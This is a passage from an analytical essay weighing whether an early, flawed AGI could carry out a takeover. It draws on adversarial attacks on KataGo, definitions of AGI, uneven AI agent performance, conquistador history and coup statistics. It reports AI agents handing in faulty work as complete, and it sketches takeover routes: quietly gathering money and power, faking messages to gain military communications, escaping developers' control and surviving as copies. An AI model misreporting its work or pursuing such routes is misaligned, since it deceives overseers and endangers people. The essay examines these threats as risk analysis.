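KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated program. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

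Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, made a more systematic attempt. They tested later versions of KataGo, which had at least twice as much of this special training. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the adversary. Finally, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. Newly trained adversaries beat every defence:

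| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defending program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic attack by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic attack by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
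| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures are for programs from 2023 and 2024. The defences had some effect, since the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. In the gift attack, which was a new discovery, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking a stone back.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause of the weakness than the type of network KataGo uses. A program that only plays against itself may seldom reach the positions that would expose its errors. KataGo's developer had suspected that its type of network judges groups of stones by a local method that fails when the groups are large, but the vision transformer, a different type of network, had the same weakness. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* found a related problem with self-play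 in its two small games. Sometimes a program reached a position that would lose against perfect play, but won because its opponent, which was the same program, also made a mistake. Training then led the program to rate the position as good.

Tseng and colleagues suggested that programs might become more robust if they trained against a wide variety of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this approach in the fighting game Street Fighter, using two methods, League and PSRO, that train agents against a population of rivals. The agents became harder to exploit than one trained by ordinary single-player methods, but a program trained to exploit them eventually won more than half of its games against every one. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

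People fighting a rogue AI would probably also try to take away its options, for instance by cutting its network access or freezing its accounts. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) examined an abstract version of this in small games, including simplified poker. An opponent that chose which of an agent's moves to block had 4.8 times the effect of random blocking in the largest poker game, compared with 2.2 times in a smaller one. More training did not help the agents recover. The largest poker game has only 5,531 states, so the result is at most a hint about what would happen in the real world.

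The newer experiments suggest that hidden weaknesses are common in agents that learn through competition, and that training against more opponents reduces these weaknesses but doesn't eliminate them. But KataGo can't use explanations, as an AGI could, and this difference supports the pessimists. People can easily explain the cyclic attack to a novice, who can then defend against it. KataGo has to learn from large numbers of examples, and what it learned from one version of the attack did not protect it well against the next. An AGI could read the research on its own weaknesses and train adversaries against copies of itself to find more. This would be expensive, since in the nine-round experiment finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The AGI's developers might well pay for it anyway, because customers don't want a product that strangers can trick.

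## Whether serious flaws rule out general intelligence

Some of titotal's critics think that "buggy AGI" is close to a contradiction, and they make three arguments. The first is that a system with serious holes in its abilities would not deserve to be called an AGI. The second is that early versions may be a mess, but the first version that works well enough to do anything will also work well enough to be a threat. The third is that a general intelligence notices what it can't do and teaches itself. An AGI that could do this might soon have few weaknesses left. Human beings are both general and flawed, so a buggy AGI is not an outright contradiction. But a critic can grant this and still say that an AGI's flaws would be too minor or too short-lived to protect anyone.

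### Whether a flawed system deserves the name

A reader asked titotal which of eight definitions of AGI he was using. The least demanding was a program that converses as fluently as the median person, and one of the most demanding was a system better than humans at every task. Between them was a system with expert skill in coding, design, manufacturing and mining, which could build copies of itself and would no longer need people. This system might never learn to charm anyone or make good art, and someone could reasonably refuse to call it an AGI for that reason, but the choice of label wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

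Published definitions also differ in how many gaps in ability they allow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 description of AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has set a higher bar. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), he wants a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can.

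*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and more exact. It defines an AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this using a psychological theory of human mental abilities that rests on more than a century of test results. It divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, working memory and vision, and only a system that scores 100% overall is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

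| Definition | What an AGI must do | Could a system with a serious gap qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Match humans at most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Hassabis | Do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do | Only if the gap affects few tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in all ten domains | Only if the gap lies outside the ten domains |

A system could meet even the strictest of these definitions and still have the flaws that titotal has in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities that educated people commonly have, and deliberately leave out specialised professional knowledge and physical skills. A system could therefore score 100% and know no more than a typical graduate about running a worldwide conspiracy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition also omits the ability to act autonomously,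 and does not specify whether a system that performs well only when prompted would qualify. To take over, an AI would have to pursue its own plan unprompted and against resistance.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single score can capture general intelligence. In their view, it depends on how many different goals a system can reach by using information, and in how many different environments. Nobody can list and weight all those goals and environments without making arbitrary choices, so two equally plausible scales could rank the same systems very differently. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. They conclude that obvious errors alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one brilliant result does not show that a system's abilities are broad.

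The definition determines which system counts as the first AGI. Suppose a laboratory builds one new system a year for five years. The second can do most office work but loses track of long projects. The fourth matches an educated adult in every domain that psychologists test. The fifth could defeat humanity. The first AGI appears three years before the fifth system under Google DeepMind's definition, but only one year before it under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. The choice of definition doesn't change when each system arrives or what opportunities people have to learn from its failures.

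So the objection that a seriously flawed system wouldn't count as AGI does not weaken titotal's argument, but it does show how either side could argue unfairly by choosing a convenient definition. A pessimist might use a loose definition to predict that AGI will arrive soon, then switch to a strict one to argue that it could take over. A sceptic might use a loose definition to show that the first AGI would fail, but that is easy to show and is little evidence about later systems.

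### Whether a working version would already be a threat

The critic who called titotal's target a straw man pointed out that software developers do not stop at a buggy first version. The critic expected them to keep improving the system, perhaps over a couple of years, and thought that even this would happen much faster than people would realise there was a problem.

titotal replied that there are two thresholds to consider. The attempt threshold is the level of ability at which a system could start a takeover attempt, and the success threshold is the level at which the attempt would probably succeed. He thinks that the success threshold is much higher, and that a huge number of AI versions will fall between the two. Development will not simply carry a system from one to the other, because developers fix a product only in the domains where they use it. The critic did not think it obvious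 that the thresholds are far apart, and added that people will probably hand more power to systems that seem smarter than they are. This is a good point, because an AI that already runs a country's payment systems has less left to conquer, whatever its flaws.

The underlying disagreement is about whether abilities improve together. If every skill improves at the same rate, a system that is good enough for demanding work may be nearly good enough for takeover. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a stronger view, that capabilities will jump sharply once developers reach AGI and that attempts to improve alignment by trial and error will therefore fail. It attributes this view to Yudkowsky and to the alignment researchers Nate Soares and John Wentworth, and says that the staff of the major AI laboratories do not share it. Such a jump could make a system capable of both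 demanding work and takeover at the same time.

The forum writer Knight Lee takes the opposite view in *the first agi may be a good engineer but bad strategist*. Lee sees no strong reason why an AI should overtake humans in engineering and wisdom at exactly the same time, unless its abilities arrive in one sudden jump. This claim is consistent with the pessimists' claim, but they disagree about whether the jump will happen.

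Current systems were useful long before their developers had removed their serious flaws. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from this report with two more from the same research, given in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

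| Kind of task | Estimated share that agents complete unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that leading models reach expert level on many hard tasks yet fail at others that most people find simple. Google DeepMind researchers call such uneven profiles "jagged".

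OpenAI's researchers nevertheless rely heavily on these agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The agents can do a great deal, even though they still fail at most of the work in some categories.

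This evidence counts against the claim that the first version able to do anything will be thoroughly debugged. A defender could reply that "anything" meant "anything as hard as a takeover". The claim is then true but trivial, because it means only that the first system good enough to take over will be good enough to take over. titotal could accept that and ask how many weaker systems come before it.

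The figures also support a broader claim than the one in titotal's reply. His paperclip-maker has gaps because nobody tests it on geopolitics. But OpenAI runs its models for more than a billion people a week, so it has strong reason to want agents that are good at writing code for those systems. If the agents fail at three-quarters of that work, serious weaknesses can survive even in a domain that matters greatly to the developer. The cause may be the difficulty of the work rather than neglect. Difficulty is arguably a better reason to expect weaknesses in an AI attempting a takeover, because developers could not remove them just by paying attention to them.

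However, a system can do serious harm without being good at everything. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models broke into real systems while holding false beliefs about their targets. This suggests that an AI could cross the attempt threshold despite serious flaws, as titotal expects, but it doesn't show how much higher the success threshold is.

One commenter suggested that an AI might be superhumanly good at alignment research but still too incompetent elsewhere to take over. Even if it were misaligned, it might produce good safety research while pretending to cooperate, and so reduce the danger from later systems. The commenter doubted that this combination was possible but gave it a probability of at least 10%. The uneven abilities of the agents at OpenAI make it look somewhat more plausible. However, researchers there say that the agents are weak at judging which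 ideas deserve attention, and good alignment research may depend on that judgment.

### Whether a general intelligence would fill its own gaps

Uneven ability may not last if a system can learn whatever it lacks. The critic who compared an AGI to an educated person with access to books made a practical version of this argument, and *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* contains a theoretical one. One participant there argues that human understanding is Turing-complete, meaning it could in principle carry out any computation. A person should then be able to model anything that anyone else can, limited only by working memory. If general intelligence is like this, a system that has it would have no permanent gaps in its abilities.

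The theoretical argument leaves out time. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and the rules of Go could in principle calculate perfect play, but would not finish before the sun burned out. A fast takeover must finish within days to months, so a gap that would take an AGI ten years to fill would hinder the takeover as much as a permanent one.

In *The bullseye framework*, titotal adds an example from his own field. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a molecule, but they cannot solve it exactly for most molecules. An oxygen molecule has 16 electrons, and each needs three coordinates to describe its position, which makes 48 coordinates in all. A plain table of the exact solution, with only 100 values for each coordinate, would contain

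100⁴⁸ = 10⁹⁶ numbers,

while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Physicists therefore use approximations, and they run experiments to find out how good each one is. titotal thinks that any plan for world domination will contain problems like this, in which knowing the theory does not remove the need to try things out.

More intelligence helps an AI use the evidence it has, but some tasks require evidence it has never collected. titotal argues that no reasoner could work out general relativity from a few webcam frames of a falling apple, because the attraction between masses is far too weak for a webcam to detect. Similarly, even a superb reasoner could not reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a record of their online chats.

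His backflip example combines these difficulties. The perfect reasoner in a robot body has read every manual and knows in general how a backflip works. But the manuals describe other bodies, so it does not know exactly how hard its own legs push, how quickly its sensors respond or how its joints behave on landing. It could practise in a simulator, but only if someone had measured the robot accurately enough to simulate it. Otherwise it has to learn these things by jumping, and it makes the first jump without knowing them.

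A commenter who expected an AGI to plan around such gaps described a takeover that would avoid them. The AGI could slowly gather money and power by exploiting human conflicts and making itself part of essential economic processes. It could eventually use faked messages to gain control of military communications, and it could do all of this through a computer. titotal thought this gradual plan far more likely to work than a factory made from proteins in a beaker, but he still expected an early AGI to fail because at some point it would have to attempt something it had never practised.

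The commenter's plan is a reasonable answer to the claim that an AGI could never take over, but a weaker answer to titotal's claim about the first AGIs, because the plan is slow. While an AGI spends years gathering power, people can study it and build other systems.

titotal's appeal to missing data also needs correcting, because AI has now done things for which nobody had an example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. Alpöge chose the starting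 point, but he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, in a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Claude could not have learned this proof from a book, but it could learn from a great deal of related mathematics, and a famous result need not depend on wholly new ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who said that an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis used many things that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. A takeover plan might also combine familiar techniques in a new way, so the lack of a past example is a poor reason to think that an AI could not devise one.

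Mathematics differs from a conspiracy mainly in its feedback. With a proof checker, an AI can find out almost at once whether a step is valid, and a wrong step wastes only computing time. Yudkowsky's reaction to the proof, which Zvi quotes, fits this explanation. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model might then solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

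Some parts of a takeover offer quick feedback. An AI soon finds out whether it has broken into a computer, or whether someone it asked for money has paid. It would find it much harder to test whether investigators suspect it, or how an army would respond to an open attack. It might get an answer only once, when it is too late to use it. The objection from learning is therefore fairly strong for the skills an AI would use in the opening stages of a takeover, but weak for the judgements that decide whether it finally succeeds.

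OpenAI's figures do not fit this explanation perfectly. Agents do badly at writing the code that runs a model, even though engineers can test much of it, and do well at answering technical questions, where errors may be harder to spot. Simple tests leave out many requirements of practical work, such as making new code fit the rest of a large system. Ramez Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and miss the messiness of real work, because they need answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. A takeover would be messy too, with no agreed specification and with opponents who change the situation.

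A system also has to notice a gap in its skills before it can fill it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. An agent that hands in faulty work as complete has either missed the fault or failed to report it. If it missed the fault, it had no reason to learn the skill it lacked.

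### Whether a later system would be as uneven

Today's agents have a handicap that an AGI might not share. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage because it could not keep learning from its experiences. People who fill their gaps with books depend on this ability, because they need to remember what they read last month, try it out and remember what went wrong. A model without it can look up a fact or read notes from an earlier session, but it does not steadily acquire a skill through practice, so its lasting weaknesses are poor evidence about a system that can learn this way.

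The definition of AGI does affect the argument here. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, an AGI must be able to store new memories as well as an educated adult, so the first AGI should be much better than GPT-5 at filling its gaps. By Google DeepMind's looser standard, the first AGI might still lack this ability and depend on its developers to retrain it, which would make titotal's argument stronger. But good memory would not solve the backflip problem, since a system can only remember the results of attempts it has made.

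The success rates are also hard to interpret. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. People tend not to give an agent work they expect it to ruin. The rates therefore cover only the tasks people delegated, and the agents might do better or worse on the rest.

Nor does an average show whether a skill is missing. An agent with a 25% success rate might complete a quarter of the tasks every time and never manage the others. Or it might have a 25% chance on each attempt at any task. The first agent has a large gap in its abilities, and the second has the skill but uses it erratically. Suppose that the second agent can recognise a correct result and that its attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

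1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

With enough retries, this agent would complete most of the work, while the first would still complete only a quarter. So the same low score could describe a system that could not do some step of a takeover at all, or one that would only need several tries at it.

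## What flawed but capable humans show

Both sides use humans as evidence because no other general intelligence has a long record of trying to gain power. Sceptics point out that brilliant people make gross errors, and that none of the eight billion people alive rules the planet. Their opponents reply that equally flawed people have conquered empires and seized governments, and that humans dominate every other species despite their flaws. Both sides have their facts broadly right, but they disagree about which of these cases an early AGI would resemble.

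### Brilliance and gross error in one mind

titotal's example of a flawed genius is Bobby Fischer, the American who became world chess champion in 1972. Fischer believed in a worldwide Jewish conspiracy, although his own mother was Jewish, and in 2001 he applauded the attacks of 11 September in a radio interview. These beliefs did not make him any worse at choosing moves. The sceptical argument continues with an upload of Fischer, meaning a working software copy of his brain. It would be a general intelligence and a superb chess player, and hardly anyone would expect it to conquer the world.

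Fischer's temperament did eventually damage his chess career. In 1975 he lost his title without playing a game, because the international federation rejected some of his conditions for the match and he refused to compete. Even a chess champion has to reach agreements with officials, and a takeover would require dealing with people far more than chess does. This episode supports titotal's argument better than Fischer's conspiracy theories do. But Fischer never tried to take over anything, so his life is weak evidence about what a deluded genius could achieve by trying.

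Psychologists have found milder forms of the same pattern in ordinary people. Keith Stanovich of the University of Toronto coined "dysrationalia" for irrational thinking in people of normal or high intelligence. In one experiment, he and Richard West told American students about a car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles. Some students read that the car was German and judged whether the United States should ban it, while others read that it was American and judged whether Germany should ban it. The students were much more willing to ban the German car, and those with high scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were about as biased as the rest.

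Stanovich also uses a puzzle about three people. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. According to Stanovich, highly intelligent people do only slightly better than others on such puzzles unless someone tells them to work through every possibility, in which case their intelligence helps a good deal.

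So the sceptics are right that intelligence does not remove systematic errors, but some errors are easy to fix. An AGI that failed the puzzle about Anne might solve it after a one-line instruction, which its developers or the AGI itself could add to every task. The bias about cars is harder to remove because the people who have it don't notice it.

### Small forces that conquered empires

Many flawed people in history have tried to take over. Daniel Kokotajlo describes three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts.

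Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the force at about 400 and the population of the Aztec empire at about 6 million. Cortés reached the capital, Tenochtitlán, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. His expedition was illegal, and he had to leave the city to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. The capital then rebelled, and in July 1520 he fought his way out with heavy losses. He then led an uprising of peoples who resented Aztec rule. In 1521 he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies, and took the city.

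Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and kidnapped the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In 1506 he helped the king plan how Portugal could gain a hold over trade in the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he had captured a string of ports that gave Portugal that hold.

Kokotajlo infers from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with only modest advantages in technology and cunning, even if it knows little about the region and its members are fighting one another. An AI might likewise need only moderately better software and strategy than its opponents, and could win much of its support through diplomacy.

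The conquest of Mexico also counts against titotal's premise that a takeover tolerates few errors. Cortés lost the capital, his hostage and much of his army, and still won little more than a year later. He recovered because he had somewhere to retreat to and allies who wanted the Aztecs gone. An AI in a similar position would need machines that its opponents could not switch off and people willing to shelter it. Whether a takeover tolerates errors therefore depends partly on how much support the AI has when it makes its first serious error.

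Another part of the essay supports titotal's argument. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, so he thinks the conquerors must also have had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century building forts and taking ports around Africa. Kokotajlo acknowledges that an early AGI would have no such experience but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for it, which titotal denies. The conquests are poor evidence either way, since nobody has shown that the conquistadors were more intelligent than the people they defeated.

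### What the critics of the comparison say

The longest argument about the essay was over disease. One critic held that smallpox and other Old World diseases, rather than technology or cunning, destroyed the American empires. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which started the civil war. The critic cited estimates that it killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. If the critic is right, the lesson for AI would be about engineered pandemics and would have little to do with small forces that have slight advantages.

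Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized the emperor and fled the capital. He also argued that the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered even if 90% of their opponents had died. Another reader pointed out that the two really disagreed about how much power an empire loses when 90% of its people die. Kokotajlo assumed it loses about 90%, while the critic thought it loses nearly all, because the chain of command collapses and nobody can organise a defence. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

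He was probably right about Cortés's early successes, which came before the epidemic. The caveat still seems worth keeping, because Cortés and Pizarro both relied on divisions among their opponents. But such divisions are common and have many causes besides disease.

Another objection is that the Spaniards' technological advantage was large rather than modest. One commenter quoted a military historian who put Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of the Old World. The historian thought steel, horses and disciplined formations might each have been enough to win. *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of forecasts about what the history books would show, similarly ranks steel armour and horses above guns, though with only 20% confidence in the full ranking. If the historian is right, the American cases show what a small force can do with an overwhelming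 advantage, and a flawed AGI might not have one. Afonso's opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did, so he is the better example of a modest advantage. But he wanted ports, and he left the great empires of the region in place.

The history of Florida casts doubt on Kokotajlo's claim that there were too few failed attempts for him to have picked out a few lucky winners. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed there in 1528 and led about 300 men inland. Only four are known to have survived. Narváez had much the same weapons as Cortés and more experience of the Americas than most, so an estimate of how often such expeditions succeed would have to include him.

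The outcome also depends on how prepared the defenders are. When an American fleet arrived to force open Japan's ports in the 1850s, the Dutch had already warned the Japanese government, and the man in charge stayed well away from the visitors. Japan made concessions, but it kept its independence and modernised. Kokotajlo offers this as a tentative example of what happens when newcomers have better technology but no advantage in experience. People facing an early AGI would be somewhere between the Japanese and the Aztecs. They would never have fought one, but people have been writing about the possibility for decades, and the Aztecs had no chance to prepare for the Spaniards in that way.

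None of the three conquests was a fast takeover in the sense used here. Cortés took two years, Afonso's plan took seven, and the Spaniards did not complete their control of the Inca lands until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. An AI might work much faster, but the argument for that has to rest on the differences between humans and software, not on these conquests.

### How often people succeed in seizing a state

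Conquests on this scale are rare, but coups are common enough to tally. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to unseat its leader, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers a longer period and also lists conspiracies that stopped short of an attempt. allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem* gives totals from a third database.

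| Source | Period | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | 50% |
| allAfrica | 1946–2025 | 299 | 302 | 50% |
| Cline Center, attempts only | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies counted as failures | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 689 | 41% |

The success rate has varied a good deal over time. According to the Pew Research Center, well over half of attempts succeeded between 1946 and 1969, but only a quarter of the 24 attempts from 2010 to late 2017 did.

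A success rate near 50% looks high for an illegal plot by fallible people. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* explains that people rarely attempt a coup without some assurance of winning, because failed plotters risk prison, exile or death. It counts 491 coups since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about one per country every 25 years. The 50% is therefore the success rate of people who judged their chances good enough to try. An AI could do much worse if it judges its chances badly, or as well or better if it waits for a good opening.

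Coup plotters also start from an unusually good position. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, they already belong to the state, and many command troops. Most AI systems have no comparable position, although a government would give AI one by using it to run its communications or weapons. A coup also has to achieve less. A successful one takes control of a single country for at least a week, whereas an AI takeover would have to bring all of humanity under lasting control.

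Adolf Hitler's first attempt to seize power falls outside this period, and it would not count as a coup by this definition anyway because he held no office. On 8 November 1923 he burst into a Munich beer hall with armed followers, declared a national revolution and made three Bavarian leaders promise their support. He then let them out of his sight, and they turned against him. The next day police fired on his march through the city, and the marchers scattered. A court convicted him of treason, but he was free by the end of 1924. He then sought power through elections, and in January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor.

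Hitler shared Fischer's delusion about a Jewish conspiracy, and it did not stop him from taking over a country of more than 60 million people. It even won him supporters. The putsch also shows that an ambitious person can badly misjudge a first attempt, survive it and succeed later by another method, even though everyone has had a warning. Sceptics can fairly answer that the second attempt took nine years and depended on a lenient court, an economic depression and politicians who thought they could control him. The flaws that had not kept him from seizing one state also helped ruin him when he tried to conquer a continent. He expected to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and twelve years after he took office he had lost everything.

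### An individual, a species or something else

The eight billion general intelligences that titotal says cannot conquer the world are individual humans. Their failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, since hardly any of them have tried, and each faces billions of others with roughly equal abilities. The claim that a flawed species dominates all others also needs correcting, because it treats humanity as a single agent.

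In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that humans owe their power mainly to sharing discoveries, accumulating them over generations and working together. She compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American is no smarter than the genius but lives in a society that has accumulated far more knowledge. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann involved, the Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs.

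Grace also finds little sign that cleverer people rule over others. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. This is reassuring if an early AGI resembles one very clever person. But Grace attributes human power to people's ability to absorb humanity's knowledge and coordinate with one another, and she guesses that AI systems would be better at both. They might lack rights, pay, trusted positions and property, all of which people could refuse to give them.

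An AGI might therefore have humanity's knowledge without its numbers or its place in the world. Copying could supply the numbers, since anyone with the file and enough hardware could run a thousand uploaded Fischers. Large numbers of copies might themselves be a route to takeover. Copies of one AI would start with the same goals, so they might obstruct one another less than human rivals, who want different things. But copying adds no skills that the original lacks, so a thousand Fischers, though brilliant at chess, would have the same trouble dealing with officials as the original.

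The copies would also share their blind spots. Human conquerors had advisers with different backgrounds, who could notice what the leader missed. If ten people check a plan, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing a fatal error, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If ten copies of an AI miss the same errors, the chance stays at 50%. Giving the copies different instructions would help with some errors, such as the one in the puzzle about Anne, but every copy of KataGo was vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Defenders who found such a weakness could use it against all the copies at once.

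Humans can have shared weaknesses too. Pizarro kidnapped an emperor thirteen years after Cortés did, and the tactic worked again because the Incas had not learned from what happened in Mexico. Modern governments communicate better, but many run the same software and so can share its vulnerabilities.

An AI's speed would help with the parts of a plan that consist of thinking and sending messages, but less with marching, building or waiting for other people to decide. If thinking had taken up a tenth of Cortés's two-year campaign, doing it instantly would have saved him about ten weeks. A modern takeover might involve much more work on computers, so speed could shorten it more, but any step that depends on human armies or factories would still run at their pace. A fast AI with a false belief would also act on it sooner, perhaps before anyone could correct it.

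Depending on followers seriously handicaps human plotters. To stage a coup, they must coordinate many people while hiding the plot from the leader, as allAfrica notes. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in a coup attempt because he could not win enough support in the army, according to Powell and Thyne. An AI working with its own copies would have fewer potential traitors. But followers also bring local knowledge, and they can refuse a foolish order. Cortés could hardly have taken Tenochtitlán without his native allies. An AI that worked without human helpers would lack their knowledge and their bodies. One that sought human help would run much the same risk of betrayal as any plotter, and people may distrust it from the start.

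An AI is more vulnerable than a human conqueror while its developers control the machines it runs on, but probably much harder to get rid of once it escapes their control. The Aztecs had no way to pause Cortés, examine his brain or rewrite his goals, whereas developers can do versions of all three to an AI they still control. Human leaders age, and a bullet in Munich in 1923 could have ended Hitler's career for good. An AI does not age, and it can start again as long as one copy survives somewhere.

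### Whether one mind can excel at everything

The two readers who argued about specialisation under *The bullseye framework* also disagreed over what human specialists show about AI. One had listed eight abilities that companies will want in an AI and that would help it take over, including strategic planning, engineering and controlling physical systems. The other, more sceptical reader granted that intelligence helps with all sorts of tasks, but thought the chance of finding one person who outperforms 99.9% of workers in every area was astronomically low.

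The size of that chance depends heavily on how closely the skills go together. If they were unrelated, the share of people in the top 0.1% for all eight would be

0.001⁸ = 10⁻²⁴,

so there would be no such person among eight billion. If the skills went together perfectly, the share would be one in a thousand, or eight million people. Between these extremes, if each skill follows a bell curve and any two have a correlation of 0.5, the share is about one in 6 million, which makes some 1,400 people.

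So talent alone doesn't make all-rounders astronomically rare. People specialise largely because reaching the top of one profession takes years, too long for anyone to do it in eight. But a developer can train one model on material from all eight fields and copy the result. The first reader likewise used the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as the guide, rather than human careers.

The sceptic still expected the best AI systems in each field to be specialised, even if they shared a common design. titotal similarly expects the most successful designs to be teams of specialised systems under a manager that need not be especially clever, and he points out that ChatGPT plays chess very badly compared with programs built for chess. Evidence since 2023 partly supports each side. General models have improved across a very wide range of work, but OpenAI's agents remain far better at some kinds of research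 task than at others.

Specialisation may also protect people less than the sceptics hope. Cortés did not have to be the best sailor, interpreter or infantryman in Mexico, because he could use people who were better. An AI could also use specialised programs as tools, and a chess program plays equally well for anyone. Specialised systems would hold back a rogue AI only if the systems or the people in charge of them refused to work for it or worked against it.

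The two readers were also partly arguing about different claims. The first asked whether an AI could surpass all humans in these skills, which the sceptic eventually accepted as possible. The sceptic mainly denied that one AI would surpass all humans and all other AIs together, and guessed that the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade was about one in a million. Human specialisation cannot support a number that small, because the estimate depends on how evenly power will be spread among future AI systems, and the careers of human specialists are not evidence about that.

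Human history shows that people can have serious flaws and still be generally intelligent, and even conquer others. We can't use it to estimate an AI's odds of success, because the answer depends on which human attempts we count. Coup plotters succeed about half the time, expeditions like those of Cortés and Narváez have an unknown success rate, and nobody has ever gained lasting control over all of humanity. Sceptics and pessimists can each cite a precedent, but neither group has a good argument that an AGI would resemble the cases it cites.

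## How errors accumulate over a takeover plan

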